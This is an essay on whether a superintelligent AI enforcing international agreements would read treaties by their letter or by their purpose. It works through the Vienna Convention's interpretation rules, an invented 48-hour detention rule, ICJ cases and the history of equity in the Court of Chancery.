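# Would a superintelligent enforcer apply agreed values by their letter or by their purpose?

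## The assumption of literal enforcement, and three kinds of slack

An international agreement is a set of commitments that states make to one another, usually in a written treaty. Signing it settles what the parties have promised, but not who will enforce it. The *enforcer* decides, in doubtful cases, whether a party has broken its promise, and acts on that decision. At present, the other parties, committees that read states' reports on themselves, and a few international courts do most of this work.

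Some writers on artificial intelligence have imagined a very different enforcer. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report on whether AI could keep institutions stable for millions of years, describes how states that disagree about values might settle on a compromise, build AI systems that embody it, and give those systems the means to enforce it, including military means. The report assumes AI about as capable as people. A *superintelligent* enforcer would be far more capable than any person at every kind of intellectual work. People often assume that such a machine would apply the text to the letter, and this assumption leads to a pessimistic argument about whether rival states could ever agree to it.

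### The argument, and the evidence for its opening steps

Human enforcement of agreed values is patchy, and states sign partly because they know this. A government can sign a rule it does not fully intend to keep, trusting the others to overlook violations. An enforcer that nobody could bribe, threaten or tire would apply every word, so this tolerance would disappear. Governments that could accept the text only because of the tolerance would then refuse to sign, or hold out for a text with much less in it.

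Human rights treaties are the natural place to look for patchy enforcement, because a government that mistreats its own citizens does no direct harm to other states, so they have little reason to police it. *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway 2002) compared ratification (a state's formal consent to a treaty) with conduct in 166 countries over nearly forty years. Ratifiers generally had better records than non-ratifiers, but non-compliance was common, and after allowing for factors such as economic development, war and democracy, ratification quite often went with *worse* records than expected. Hathaway warned against reading this as cause and effect, because countries with bad records may be keener to ratify, or outsiders may know more about abuses in countries that have signed. Later studies disagree. *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (Fariss 2017) argued that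 monitors have come to judge governments by a changing standard, which hides real improvement, and that with an allowance for this, ratification goes with greater respect for rights. *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (Simmons) also found better practice on average, especially in countries that are neither stable autocracies nor stable democracies. But the political scientist Emily Hencken Ritter thinks the treaties work best against the most repressive governments, as *Human rights treaties benefit the world's most oppressed* (Entman 2019) reports. *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui 2005) called ratification window dressing in many cases, but credited global civil society with real gains. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* (Poirier and Hoffman) pooled studies of many kinds of treaty and found no measurable effect for the human rights ones.

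Most of that dispute is about whether treaties improve conduct on average. The argument here depends only on the weaker claim that many states break treaties they have ratified and suffer little for it, which can be true even if the average effect is positive. Simmons's view does limit that claim, because she accepts that governments sometimes ratify betting that they will face little pressure to comply, but doesn't think this is typical. She looks for that pressure from people with a stake in the rights rather than from the United Nations.

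It is harder to show that states sign *because* enforcement is weak. The most suggestive evidence is in one of Hathaway's footnotes, which compares countries scoring at least 6 out of 10 for democracy. Those with the worst torture ratings had joined the Torture Convention about as often as those with the best (51% against 49%). But only 2% of the worst had accepted the convention's optional Article 21, which allows other parties to file complaints against a state, compared with 42% of the best. It seems that governments that torture will make the promise but decline the procedure for holding them to it. Hathaway's explanation is that a treaty also expresses a position, and where monitoring is weak and outside pressure is strong, a government earns credit for that position whether or not it acts on it. The figures fit this explanation but don't prove it, since ratification rates do not reveal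 motives and a government may have other reasons for keeping foreign complaints out.

If a complaints procedure deters the worst offenders from joining, a tireless enforcer would presumably deter them more. But a state that submits to strict enforcement also gets strict enforcement against its rivals. *AGI and Lock-in* treats AI enforcers as a possible solution to commitment problems, in which all sides would gain from a deal but none can trust the others to keep it. Better enforcement could therefore attract governments that had stayed out because they expected others to cheat, even as it drove away those that meant to cheat. This attraction is probably stronger for arms control, where a rival's breach is dangerous, than for the treatment of prisoners abroad.

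### Incorruptible and literal

The claim that an enforcer that can't be bribed and doesn't tire would apply every word is the weakest step in the argument, because it treats two properties as one. An enforcer is *incorruptible* if neither its own interests nor pressure from others sways its decisions. It is *literal* if it decides only by the ordinary meaning of the words, whatever the parties meant them to achieve. A *purposive* enforcer instead decides by what the parties meant the agreement to achieve, and treats the words as evidence of that purpose and usually as a limit on how far it may go.

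Among human officials, honesty and literal enforcement often occur separately. A customs officer who takes a bribe can still apply the rules literally, approving a shipment because its paperwork is in order even though he knows the crates hold contraband. A bribed judge can justify a ruling entirely by the law's purpose. An honest clerk may reject every application that arrives a day late, while an equally honest colleague may accept one that was delayed by a fire at the post office.

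Incorruptibility and literal enforcement may seem to belong together because people often use literal rules to prevent corruption. An official who can make exceptions for hard cases can also make them for friends, and outsiders have difficulty telling which he has done, so legislators take away his power to make any exceptions. This is a good reason to hold a corruptible enforcer to the letter of the rules, but it gives us no reason to expect an incorruptible one to be literal. If anything, incorruptibility removes one reason to demand literalism.

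The AI institutions in *AGI and Lock-in* illustrate the separation. According to the paper, developers could make AI systems pursue an intended goal more single-mindedly than people do, since most people also want things like survival, status and sex. Yet these systems would not be literal. They could spend a long time learning the relevant concepts, discuss a wide variety of edge cases with the institution's stakeholders, and come to a strong understanding of the institution's purpose. These claims concern what might be feasible after someone solves the alignment problem, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend, and are not evidence about how existing systems apply rules.

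### The 48-hour rule

An invented treaty illustrates the difference. Its only rule is that no state may hold anyone for more than 48 hours without bringing that person before a judge. In the preamble, the parties state that they want to stop governments from locking people up without an independent check. This is the treaty's *declared purpose*, the aim that the parties stated or that a reader can find in the text and its public record.

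*Slack* is a party's room to depart from its signed agreement without consequence. Under the 48-hour rule there are three kinds, which differ more than their shared name suggests.

A river floods a provincial town, and the courthouse closes for three days. The police have a burglary suspect in the cells. They log the arrest, let him telephone a lawyer, and take him to the judge on the morning the building reopens, 70 hours after they picked him up. The words forbid this and the purpose, on most views, does not. Such a case is an *over-inclusion*. Human enforcers would let it go, and few people would call that a failure of enforcement. A literal enforcer imposes the sanction. (A sceptic might ask why nobody fetched the judge by boat or held the hearing by telephone. A purposive enforcer would have to ask that too, whereas a literal one can stop at the clock.)

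In a neighbouring country, the police release a prisoner after 47 hours, let him walk as far as the gate, and arrest him again, repeating this for a month. No single detention exceeds 48 hours, so each one taken separately complies with the wording of the rule, although no judge has seen the man all month. This is a *loophole*, a case that the words allow although it defeats the purpose. A literal enforcer has nothing to sanction here, however vigilant it is. *Treaty-Following AI* describes agents that obey their state except where obedience would breach a designated treaty. It lists the exploitation of loopholes by states or their AI agents among the obstacles to agreements on advanced AI.

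A third government holds dissidents for six weeks without a hearing. This breaks the letter of the rule and defeats its purpose, and the government has no excuse such as a flood. Other states know but say nothing, because they buy its gas or have similar cells themselves. This is a *tolerated breach*, the only kind of slack that the argument about signing in bad faith concerns. A government that relies on it would not be helped by an enforcer that applied the rule by its purpose, since a six-week detention violates that purpose even more clearly than it violates the 48-hour limit.

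### Counting the cases

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 contested cases arise under the treaty in a year. Twenty resemble the flood, and twenty resemble the 47-hour re-arrests. The other sixty plainly breach both the treaty's words and its purpose, and become tolerated breaches if the other parties let them pass. Both enforcers sanction these sixty. The literal enforcer also sanctions the flood cases, while the purposive enforcer sanctions the re-arrests instead. Each sanctions 80 cases, but they disagree about 40.

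With a different mix the totals separate:

| Invented cases | Even mix | Many floods, few tricks |
|---|---|---|
| Over-inclusions | 20 | 35 |
| Loopholes | 20 | 5 |
| Plain breaches | 60 | 60 |
| Literal enforcer sanctions | 80 | 95 |
| Purposive enforcer sanctions | 80 | 65 |

If there are *o* over-inclusions, *l* loopholes and *b* plain breaches, the literal enforcer sanctions *o* + *b* cases and the purposive one *l* + *b*. The difference, *o* − *l*, does not depend on the number of plain breaches. Purposive application is more lenient only where over-inclusions outnumber loopholes. With 5 over-inclusions, 35 loopholes and 60 plain breaches, it would be harsher, sanctioning 95 cases where the literal enforcer sanctions 65.

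The mix would also change, because governments that face a literal enforcer have a strong incentive to turn their plain breaches into loopholes. If, starting from the even mix, they converted 40 of the 60 plain breaches into 47-hour re-arrests, the literal enforcer's total would fall from 80 to 40, while the purposive enforcer would still sanction 80. Literal enforcement can thus leave a good deal of slack for whoever has the most skilled lawyers.

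These totals assume that the rule's wording allows the purposive reading. In the example it does, because a man whom the police seize again at the gate has arguably never stopped being "held". Where the wording doesn't allow that reading, an enforcer that treats the wording as a strict limit must leave the loophole open. If that were true of every loophole, the enforcer would sanction only the 60 plain breaches in either mix.

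None of this helps the government with the dissidents. Both enforcers sanction all 60 plain breaches, so if human enforcement had caught 6 of them, either machine would sanction 54 more. Literalism would contribute very little to the loss of tolerance lamented in the argument, which would happen because the enforcer is incorruptible and thorough. The argument's conclusion may therefore hold even if the assumption about literal application is false.

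Only an enforcer that honoured *private expectations* would allow the plain breaches. A private expectation is what a party expected to have to do when it signed, and which breaches it expected others to overlook. The third government signed the 48-hour rule expecting to go on holding dissidents for weeks. That expectation was real, and in a loose sense part of what the government "meant" by signing. But it isn't in the text or the public record, the government has an obvious motive to exaggerate it afterwards, and another party may have signed in the honest belief that everyone would comply. An enforcer that tried to honour all these expectations would have no common standard to apply.

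A capable AI might nonetheless find out what the expectations were, which human courts can seldom do. The systems in *AGI and Lock-in* might store a huge amount of data about an institution's original stakeholders to predict what they would have thought about new situations. Data rich enough to show what these stakeholders wanted to achieve would probably also show what some of them hoped to get away with. The designers would then have to decide which of the two the enforcer should serve, because an instruction to follow "the parties' intentions" could mean either.

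How much of the original argument survives depends partly on law. If treaty law required literal application, a faithful enforcer would have to be literal whatever its abilities. But the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 treaty on how treaties work, directs interpreters to good faith and to a treaty's object and purpose as well as to the ordinary meaning of its terms. The answer also depends on what machines actually do with the rules people give them, since a designer who wants a purposive enforcer may not get one, and on which slack returns in practice. An enforcer that reads for purpose might forgive only the flood, or it might also leave governments enough room to protect the six-week detentions. Where the purpose does not settle a case, as in the question about the boat and the telephone, the enforcer has *discretion*, a freedom to choose between outcomes that the agreed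 standards leave open. The parties could keep an *override*, the power to correct or replace the enforcer's interpretation, but they would have to judge when to use it against a system that reasons better than they do.

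## The Vienna Convention: good faith, ordinary meaning, and object and purpose

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains the main rules for interpreting treaties. The International Law Commission, a group of legal experts who prepare drafts for the United Nations, wrote the first version, and 110 nations met in Vienna in 1968 and 1969 to settle the text, according to the U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971). The United States signed it in 1970 but has never ratified it. However, international courts treat the articles on interpretation as customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the Convention. Rival powers could write special rules of interpretation for their own treaty, an option that *Treaty-Following AI* considers alongside agents that apply the Vienna rules by default. If they wrote no such rules, the enforcer would use the Vienna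 rules.

Even a literal enforcer needs rules of interpretation. *Article 31 General rule of interpretation*, a chapter of legal commentary, points out that nobody can apply a rule without first having some understanding of its scope. Under the invented 48-hour rule, someone has to decide whether the police began to "hold" the burglary suspect when they stopped him in the street or when they locked the cell.

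### What an interpreter may look at

Article 26 obliges parties to perform a treaty in good faith. Lawyers call this principle *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"). The article was among the least controversial parts of the draft, and in the United Nations' *29th meeting of the Committee of the Whole* (1968), Pakistan's delegate was glad that nobody had asked to delete it. It covers how parties act as well as how they read the treaty. A government that opens the prison gate for a minute to restart the clock can claim to observe the 48-hour limit, but it is hard to call this performance in good faith.

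Article 31(1) extends good faith to interpretation and requires an interpreter to give the treaty's terms their ordinary meaning "in their context and in the light of its object and purpose". The Commission's commentary, printed with the conference documents (United Nations, 1971), finds three principles in this sentence: good faith follows from the duty to keep agreements, the parties presumably intended what their words ordinarily mean, and a term's ordinary meaning cannot be determined in the abstract, without its context and the treaty's object and purpose. Literal application uses the second principle and drops the third, so an enforcer that decided by ordinary meaning alone would depart from Article 31(1), even if it believed it was being strict.

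The remaining provisions set out what else an interpreter considers. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Provision | What the interpreter considers | Under the 48-hour rule |
|---|---|---|
| 31(2) | Context: the whole text with its preamble and annexes, agreements that all the parties made when concluding the treaty, and documents by some parties that the others accepted as related to it | The preamble about stopping detention without an independent check |
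| 31(3)(a) | A later agreement between the parties on interpretation or application | A declaration by every party that a hearing by video counts |
| 31(3)(b) | Later practice that establishes the parties' agreement on interpretation | Years of video hearings, openly reported and accepted by all |
| 31(3)(c) | Other rules of international law that apply between the parties | Another treaty between them on the independence of judges |
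| 31(4) | A special meaning, if someone establishes that the parties intended it | Proof that "judge" included certain magistrates |
| 32 | Supplementary means, including the drafting records and the circumstances in which the parties concluded the treaty | Minutes of a debate about natural disasters |

An interpreter must consider everything listed in Article 31, where it exists. Under Article 32, the interpreter may also consult the drafting records to confirm a meaning already reached under Article 31, or to determine the meaning, but only if Article 31 has left it ambiguous or obscure or has led to a result that is "manifestly absurd or unreasonable". The Commission ranked drafting records second because they show what people said before there was an agreement and are often incomplete or misleading.

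A party that claims a special meaning under Article 31(4) has to prove it. The Commission's example was a 1933 dispute over eastern Greenland. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's International Court, took "Greenland" to mean the whole island shown on maps and required any party claiming an unusual meaning to prove it.

The Commission said the order of the elements in Article 31 was logical, not a ranking by importance, in reply to several governments that feared interpreters would treat it as one. An interpreter starts with the text, then adds closely connected material, then later material, but considers them all together in "a single combined operation". The Commission also conceded that interpretation is "to some extent an art, not an exact science", and for that reason left most of the traditional maxims out of the draft. Two honest interpreters can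 consider the same elements and reach different results. An AI enforcer would have this discretion too, unless the parties gave it narrower rules.

### Effectiveness

The traditional maxim *ut res magis valeat quam pereat*, roughly "better that the thing should work than that it should fail", did survive, though without an article of its own. Lawyers usually call it the principle of effectiveness. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, used it in the Corfu Channel case of 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had damaged British warships. The two states had agreed to ask the Court whether Albania was responsible and whether there was any duty to pay compensation. Albania argued that this did not allow the Court to set the amount. The Court decided that it could, because it would not read a provision of such an agreement as having no effect, and because neither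 state's later behaviour had suggested such a limit.

The Commission thought that Article 31(1) already contained whatever was sound in the maxim. When a treaty is open to two interpretations and only one enables it to have "appropriate effects", good faith and the treaty's object and purpose require that interpretation. The Commission did not want a separate article on the maxim because it might encourage people to stretch the meaning of treaties in the name of effectiveness.

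So an enforcer can use the principle only to choose between readings that the words can bear, even if another reading would serve the purpose better. Bringing prisoners before a judge after 24 hours would protect them better than doing so after 48, but an enforcer could not read "48" as "24", because the parties agreed on how much protection to give as well as on the aim.

### The re-arrest and the flood

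If the police release a prisoner after 47 hours and seize him again at the gate, whether they break the rule depends on the meaning of "hold". In ordinary usage, it could refer to each unbroken spell in a cell or to the whole period in which the police keep a man in their power. The preamble, which is part of the context under Article 31(2), is about detention without an independent check. On the first reading, any police force could avoid that check indefinitely by releasing and seizing the prisoner again every other day. The second reading gives the rule an appropriate effect, so an enforcer applying Article 31 should close this loophole.

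The flood case is harder because "more than 48 hours" is unambiguous, and 70 hours exceeds that limit whatever the treaty's purpose. The police might appeal to the exception for absurd results in Article 32, but it only lets an interpreter turn to supplementary means, and the Commission insisted on keeping it narrow to protect the authority of the ordinary meaning. Punishing a police force for a three-day delay in a flood may be harsh, but it is probably not *manifestly* absurd, particularly if a boat was available in the town.

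There is more room to interpret the other half of the rule by its purpose. The police must bring the suspect "before a judge", and a telephone hearing might satisfy those words because it provides the independent check that the parties wanted. This reading would help a police force only if it had telephoned the judge rather than simply waiting for the water to go down.

Such a force would need an excuse rather than an interpretation. In its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), the International Law Commission deliberately omitted the grounds on which a state may justify failing to perform a treaty, and left them to the separate law of state responsibility. One such ground is *force majeure*, an irresistible force or unforeseen event, beyond a state's control, that makes performance materially impossible. The enforcer would therefore still have to ask about the boat and the telephone,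 but to decide whether a hearing was possible, not what "48 hours" means.

This means the Vienna enforcer could be stricter than either of the simpler ones. In the earlier even mix of invented cases, with 20 floods, 20 re-arrests and 60 plain breaches, the literal and purposive enforcers each sanctioned 80. An enforcer that treats clear words as a limit, but uses purpose to choose between possible meanings, sanctions the re-arrests, the plain breaches and every flood case in which a hearing was possible, for a total between 80 and 100. States that feared a literal machine because it was strict would have no reason to prefer this one, unless they were worried about rigid judgments in cases like the flood. Even then they would need to draft better, perhaps by writing "promptly" instead of a number, or by adding an exception for disasters.

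### The dispute over the text

The Commission based its rule on the presumption that the text is the authentic expression of the parties' intentions, so an interpreter should work out what the text means rather than investigate afresh what the parties had in mind. The commentary describes two other schools. One looked mainly for the parties' intentions as distinct from the text, and used drafting records freely to find them. The other gave so much weight to object and purpose that an interpreter might go beyond the original intentions, or even diverge from them.

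Myres McDougal, a Yale law professor who served on the American delegation at Vienna, thought the Commission's draft relied far too heavily on the text. In his view, words have no settled meaning apart from who used them, to whom and in what circumstances, and an interpreter who claims to start from the ordinary meaning has already made unacknowledged choices. McDougal wanted interpreters to consider all the evidence together to find the expectations that the parties genuinely shared.

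The United States proposed an amendment along these lines. *Vienna Conference on the Law of Treaties* (1968) records its wording. An interpreter would determine the meaning of the terms "in the light of all relevant factors". The amendment listed nine, including the context, the objects and purposes, later practice, the preparatory work and the circumstances of the treaty's conclusion. It dropped the words "ordinary meaning". It also removed the separate article on supplementary means, because drafting records now had the same standing as the other factors.

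According to United Nations records, the conference's main committee rejected the amendment by 66 votes to 8, with 10 abstentions. It also rejected a smaller proposal from Tanzania by 54 to 8, with 25 abstentions. That proposal would have kept the two articles separate but let interpreters consult supplementary means, such as drafting records, without first finding an ambiguity or absurdity. The larger number of abstentions suggests that governments were less sure about drafting records than about the primacy of the text. The committee did give purpose more weight in the neighbouring article on treaties in several languages. The Commission had told interpreters to reconcile versions that differ in meaning. The United States and the Republic of Viet-Nam proposed choosing the meaning closest to the object and purpose, and the committee settled on the meaning that best reconciles the versions,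 "having regard to the object and purpose".

The Commission's own draft required interpreters to consider object and purpose, so none of these votes was for literal application. The disagreement was about whether the words come first. One of the Commission's reasons, that the records of a negotiation can be incomplete or misleading, would be weaker than it was in 1968 if a machine enforcer had sat through the negotiation and questioned every delegation. But the better reason still holds, which is that the delegations argued about many things and consented only to the text. Even a system that knew exactly what each delegation had hoped for would have to decide which of those hopes the others had accepted.

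### Two cases at the edge of the words

Decisions are a better guide than the articles to how far the wording can stretch. Two opinions of the International Court of Justice, one from before the Convention and one from shortly after the conference, differ widely on this.

The peace treaties that Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania signed in 1947 obliged them to respect human rights. By 1949 the United States, Britain and other former enemies were accusing them of breaking this obligation. Under each treaty, disputes would eventually go to a three-member commission, with one representative from each side and a third member from another country, chosen jointly. If the two sides couldn't agree within a month, either could ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint the third member. The three governments denied that there was any dispute and refused to name their own representatives.

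In March 1950 the Court found that disputes existed and that the three governments had a duty to appoint their representatives. They still refused. In July the Court advised, by 11 votes to 2, that the Secretary-General could not appoint the third member so that a commission of two could go ahead. The treaties gave him that power only if the parties failed to agree on the third member, which presupposed that both sides had already named their own. The parties had consented to a commission of three, not two. The Court accepted that the three states were responsible for a breach in refusing to appoint representatives, but the breach did not give anyone a power that the treaties had withheld. The Court held that its duty was to interpret the treaties, not to revise them, and that the aim of making them effective could not justify a reading "contrary to their letter and spirit".

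Judge John Read of Canada dissented, arguing that a government should not be able to rely on its own breach to defeat a procedure it had accepted. On the majority's reading, either side could block the procedure, which made it close to useless for compulsory settlement. It helps Read's case that the treaties allowed the commission to decide by majority, since two members who agreed could have outvoted the third even if he had attended.

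The re-arrest, where purpose defeats a similar trick, differs from the majority's case in what a broad reading would extend, so the majority's answer is less rigid than the comparison suggests. Reading "hold" broadly gives full effect to a duty that the state accepted, whereas reading the appointment clause broadly would have enlarged the powers of an outsider, which the Court said come only from the parties' consent. The Court had no difficulty finding the three governments in breach. A superintelligent enforcer could follow the same division, reading the parties' duties by their purpose and its own powers by their letter. States wary of handing over too much might insist on this. The drawback is the one seen in 1950, when three governments escaped a hearing by refusing to appoint anyone to it.

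The Namibia opinion of 1971 went far in the other direction. South Africa was still governing Namibia after the United Nations had ended its authority to do so, and the Security Council asked the Court what the legal consequences were. South Africa objected that the request was invalid because two permanent members, Britain and the Soviet Union, had abstained. Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires nine votes for Council decisions on anything but procedure, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members", and an abstention is not, on its face, a concurring vote.

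The Court rejected the objection. It found that the Council's presidents and members, particularly the permanent members, had for many years consistently treated a voluntary abstention as no obstacle to adopting a resolution. A permanent member had to vote against a resolution to block it. This practice continued unchanged after states amended Article 27 in 1965, and the members of the United Nations generally accepted it. The Court called it a general practice of the organisation and did not rest its conclusion on the Vienna Convention, which was not yet in force. Its reasoning is nonetheless close to Article 31(3)(b), and it shows that settled practice can greatly affect how words that appear clear are interpreted.

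### Whether tolerated breach can become law

The government that holds dissidents for six weeks might try to rely on the Namibia opinion. The detentions have gone on openly for years, and no other party has complained. If practice could make an abstention compatible with "concurring votes", perhaps it could make a six-week detention compatible with "48 hours".

However, practice counts under Article 31(3)(b) only if it "establishes the agreement of the parties regarding its interpretation", in the final wording reproduced in *Comment on the ILC Draft Conclusions*. The Commission had written "understanding", and the conference changed this to "agreement". Not every party has to take part in the practice, but the Commission was clear that the parties as a whole must accept it.

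The Commission had also wanted to go further and, in draft Article 38, allow practice to *modify* a treaty if it established the parties' agreement to do so. The debate, in the United Nations' *38th meeting of the Committee of the Whole* (1968), was largely about tolerated breach, though the delegates did not use that term. Tanzania's representative thought that the article would introduce a rule permitting breach. The Dutch delegate feared that a treaty would change automatically wherever some parties had failed to fulfil it for long enough. Guinea's delegate feared that states which kept to the text would suffer for doing so while a majority drifted away from it. The American delegate worried that vice-consuls and third secretaries might misread a treaty and so alter it without their governments' knowledge. Turkey objected that if lenient practice could change a treaty, parties would become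 unyielding to prevent such changes, and the article would destroy the flexibility it was supposed to protect.

The article's defenders answered some of these objections well. Argentina's delegate asked where the violation was if all the parties agreed to apply a treaty differently. Italy's delegate observed that practice had sometimes modified treaties that might otherwise have had tragic consequences. Sir Humphrey Waldock, the British lawyer who had guided the draft through the Commission, complained that critics were overlooking the requirement that the parties agree. He based the article on good faith, reasoning that a state that takes a position on what a treaty means, and lets another state act on it, cannot afterwards call that act illegal.

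The committee deleted the article by 53 votes to 15, with 26 abstentions. The effect of the deletion is less certain than the margin suggests. Israel's delegate voted for the deletion but remarked that interpretation through practice and modification through practice have substantially the same consequences, and the Namibia opinion three years later tends to support his view. In its 2018 conclusions on subsequent agreements and practice, the Commission presumed that parties who apply a treaty in a certain way mean to interpret it, not to amend it. It also observed that states and courts have not generally recognised a power to modify a treaty by practice.

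The same conclusions also address silence, and under them the government with the dissidents is in a weak position. An agreement under Article 31(3)(b) requires a common understanding of the treaty's meaning that the parties know about and accept. Silence can count as acceptance only when the circumstances call for a reaction. Parties that have merely agreed not to apply a treaty for a time, or to adopt a practical arrangement, have not normally taken a position on its meaning.

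The neighbouring states that say nothing about the six-week detentions may want to protect their gas supply or avoid scrutiny of their own prisons, so their silence doesn't show how they interpret the number 48. Silence is especially poor evidence of agreement in human rights law, because other states have so little reason to protest. The practice of abstaining in the Security Council, by contrast, was public and on the record. The permanent members whose veto it affected relied on it themselves, and none of them had to deny what they were doing.

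A more determined government could try to meet the test by announcing that it reads the rule as allowing six weeks in cases of subversion, notifying every other party, and openly holding prisoners on that basis for decades. Circumstances would then call for a reaction, and if all the other parties accepted the reading or adopted it themselves, an interpreter would have to take their agreement into account. It would still be open to dispute whether six weeks can be an interpretation of 48 hours or is really an amendment. If it was accepted as an interpretation, the detentions would no longer be a tolerated breach, and the rule would have changed for every party, including the government's rivals. Most governments that rely on tolerance would gain little from this, because they want credit for promising 48 hours and would lose it by publicly claiming six weeks.

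Silence can have a more modest effect outside the law of interpretation. Under the law of state responsibility, a state that has acquiesced for long enough may lose its own right to complain about a past breach, though the treaty itself does not change. A neighbour's acquiescence could therefore stop the enforcer from acting if its mandate is to act only when an injured party asks, but not if the parties have told it to act on its own initiative.

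### Intentions that a government keeps to itself

Another legal argument for tolerance is that the government never intended to stop its detentions. If a treaty expresses the intentions of its parties, that intention should presumably count too.

Article 31 allows an interpreter to consider only the intentions that the parties shared. Even a written statement by one party counts as context only if the others accepted it as related to the treaty. An undisclosed intention has an even weaker claim to be considered, and an enforcer that found one in the minutes of a cabinet meeting would have no legal reason to give it effect. If a secret intention could reduce a party's obligations, Article 26 would bind only the parties that had meant to comply from the start.

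A state can also openly promise less by attaching a *reservation* when it signs or ratifies a treaty. This is a unilateral statement that excludes or changes the effect of particular provisions for that state. Under the International Law Commission's draft, other parties can object to a reservation. If they accept it, the provisions change to the same extent for them in their dealings with the reserving state. A reservation is not allowed if it is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose, so a state surely could not attach "we may hold dissidents for six weeks" to the 48-hour rule. A government that keeps the same condition secret is seeking better terms than it could have got by stating it.

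An agreement that all the parties know about but the public does not is a harder case. Suppose all the governments had signed a confidential protocol on the same day, agreeing that "48 hours" would not apply to dissidents. Article 31(2)(a) covers any agreement between all the parties in connection with the treaty's conclusion, and it does not require publication. An enforcer that strictly followed the Vienna rules would have to take the protocol into account, even though the preamble pointed the other way and the prisoners had never heard of it. States could rule this out by providing that only published documents count.

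Without a protocol, though, even an expectation that every government held would not be enough. Each government may have privately assumed that enforcement would be slack, but that is a prediction about what will happen after a breach, and it does not change what the rule means. If a tenant signs a lease forbidding dogs, and both he and the landlord are confident that the landlord will never check, they still have not agreed that dogs are allowed.

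## Equity: correcting a rule where its words go wrong

Under the Vienna rules, an enforcer could not excuse the police in the flooded town by reading "48 hours" as 70. A much older tradition, *equity*, would let a judge excuse them. Equity means correcting a general rule in a particular case where applying it as written would be unjust. Aristotle gave the classic account of it.

### Aristotle's absent lawgiver

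Aristotle argues in *The Nicomachean Ethics* that lawgivers have to speak in general terms even about matters on which no general statement is always right, so they knowingly lay down what holds only in most cases. He blames neither them nor the law, because human affairs are too varied for anyone to do better. When an exceptional case arises, he says, the judge should correct the omission by deciding as the lawgiver would have if present. He compares this to builders bending a flexible measure to the shape of a stone.

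Equity and mercy have different grounds, though they are easy to confuse. Etherton (2017) ended a lecture on equity with a line from the American legal scholar Roscoe Pound that draws a parallel between them: "Law must be tempered with equity, even as justice with mercy." A merciful judge spares someone who deserves the penalty, while Aristotle's judge concludes that the lawgiver, had he foreseen the case, would not have wanted a penalty. The police in the flood can appeal to equity because the states that wrote the 48-hour rule would presumably have made an exception for a courthouse under water. The government that holds dissidents for six weeks can only ask for mercy, since the parties wrote the rule to prevent such detentions.

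Aristotle comes closer to leniency when he describes the equitable person, who tends to take less than his share even with the law on his side. This is a virtue when the rights he gives up are his own, but the neighbouring states that keep quiet about the dissidents are giving up the prisoners' rights.

*Aristotle on Equity, Law, and Justice* connects Aristotle's doctrine of equity not only with the lawgiver's intent but also with conflicts between distributive justice (fair shares) and corrective justice (putting wrongs right). If a judge has to weigh one against the other, guessing what the lawgiver would have decided may not be enough.

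### The Chancellor's conscience

For centuries England had a separate court for equity, the Court of Chancery, under the Lord Chancellor. The ordinary royal courts applied the common law and mostly ordered the losing side to pay money or hand over property. Chancery could order a person to do something or to stop doing it. Its work included trusts, mortgages and fraud. Kerly's *An Historical Sketch of the Equitable Jurisdiction of the Court of Chancery* (1890) traces the history of that work.

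Suppose a landowner transferred a farm to a friend who promised to hold it for the owner's children. The common law courts treated the friend as the owner, but Chancery made him keep his promise. Or suppose a borrower mortgaged his land and repaid the loan a day late. At common law the lender could keep the land, but Chancery let the borrower redeem it by paying what he owed. Chancery was stricter than the common law with the friend, who was using a loophole, and more lenient with the borrower, who was caught by a rule that reached beyond its purpose.

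The dispute over Chancery's power over the other courts came to a head in the Earl of Oxford's Case of 1615. A Cambridge college had sold land in London through the Queen to get around a statute that made most such sales void. Later owners built houses there. The college then leased the land to someone else, and the common law judges held that the original sale was void. Lord Ellesmere, the Chancellor, nevertheless protected the owners who had built there.

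His first reason, recorded in *The Earl of Oxford's Case In Chancery*, was close to Aristotle's. People's actions are so various that no general law can fit them all. His second was that the Chancellor's job was to correct people's consciences. He would set aside a judgment because of the winner's "hard conscience", even if the common law judges had made no error. This second reason gave him much more room than the first, because he had to rely on his own conscience to condemn someone else's, rather than trying to work out what the lawgiver would have said.

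The common law judges were furious because Chancery could stop people from enforcing their judgments, which in practice put it above them. Some threatened Chancery litigants with *praemunire*, an old offence of taking a case outside the king's courts. King James I settled the quarrel in Chancery's favour. Francis Bacon took over the court in 1617. In his *Speech at First Taking His Seat in Chancery*, he dismissed the threats as noise and said that refusing all relief after a judgment would ruin unfortunate subjects.

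Under the heading *Equity* in his *Table Talk*, the lawyer and scholar John Selden complained that equity, unlike law, gives people no measure they can rely on, because it depends on the conscience of whoever is Chancellor. He compared this to making the Chancellor's foot the standard of length, which would then change from one Chancellor to the next.

Selden's complaint applies even if every Chancellor is honest. A single AI enforcer would remove the variation between one Chancellor and the next, but states would still want to know what standard it would apply before they signed. *The Chancellor's Case*, a Maryland law report, reprints a later attack on Lord Mansfield, the chief judge of a common law court, that is even closer to the worry about a machine. Its writer accused Mansfield of bringing in "unsettled notions of equity" and of consulting "the purity of his own conscience" instead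 of the law. He thought that such decisions alarmed the public too little, because people looked at each one separately and did not notice where they led. An incorruptible enforcer whose rulings all seemed fair could change an agreement a good deal in this way before anybody objected.

### How Chancery became tolerable

Chancery had changed by the time of Gee v Pritchard (1818), two centuries after Ellesmere. A woman wanted to stop her stepson from publishing her private letters to him. Lord Eldon, the Chancellor, ruled for her because she had a property right in the letters, and refused to base the decision on the hurt that publication would cause her. He said that the court's doctrines should be almost as settled and uniform as those of the common law, though judges should apply them according to the circumstances of each case. He added that nothing would pain him more on leaving office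 than to think he had justified the reproach that the court's equity varied like the Chancellor's foot.

This consistency depended on judges giving reasons. Early printed reports of Chancery cases were mostly short notes of the facts and the order, often without reasons, so a later Chancellor had little to follow. Fuller reports let lawyers compare decisions and point out when a judge had departed from an earlier one. A dissatisfied party could also appeal to the House of Lords, and Parliament could pass a statute to replace a doctrine it disliked. Controlling the court as a whole was harder, and Kerly describes failed attempts to reform it in the 1650s.

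As a result, Chancery lost some of the flexibility that had justified it. A litigant whose case fitted no recognised doctrine could now lose there too, for much the same reason he had lost at common law.

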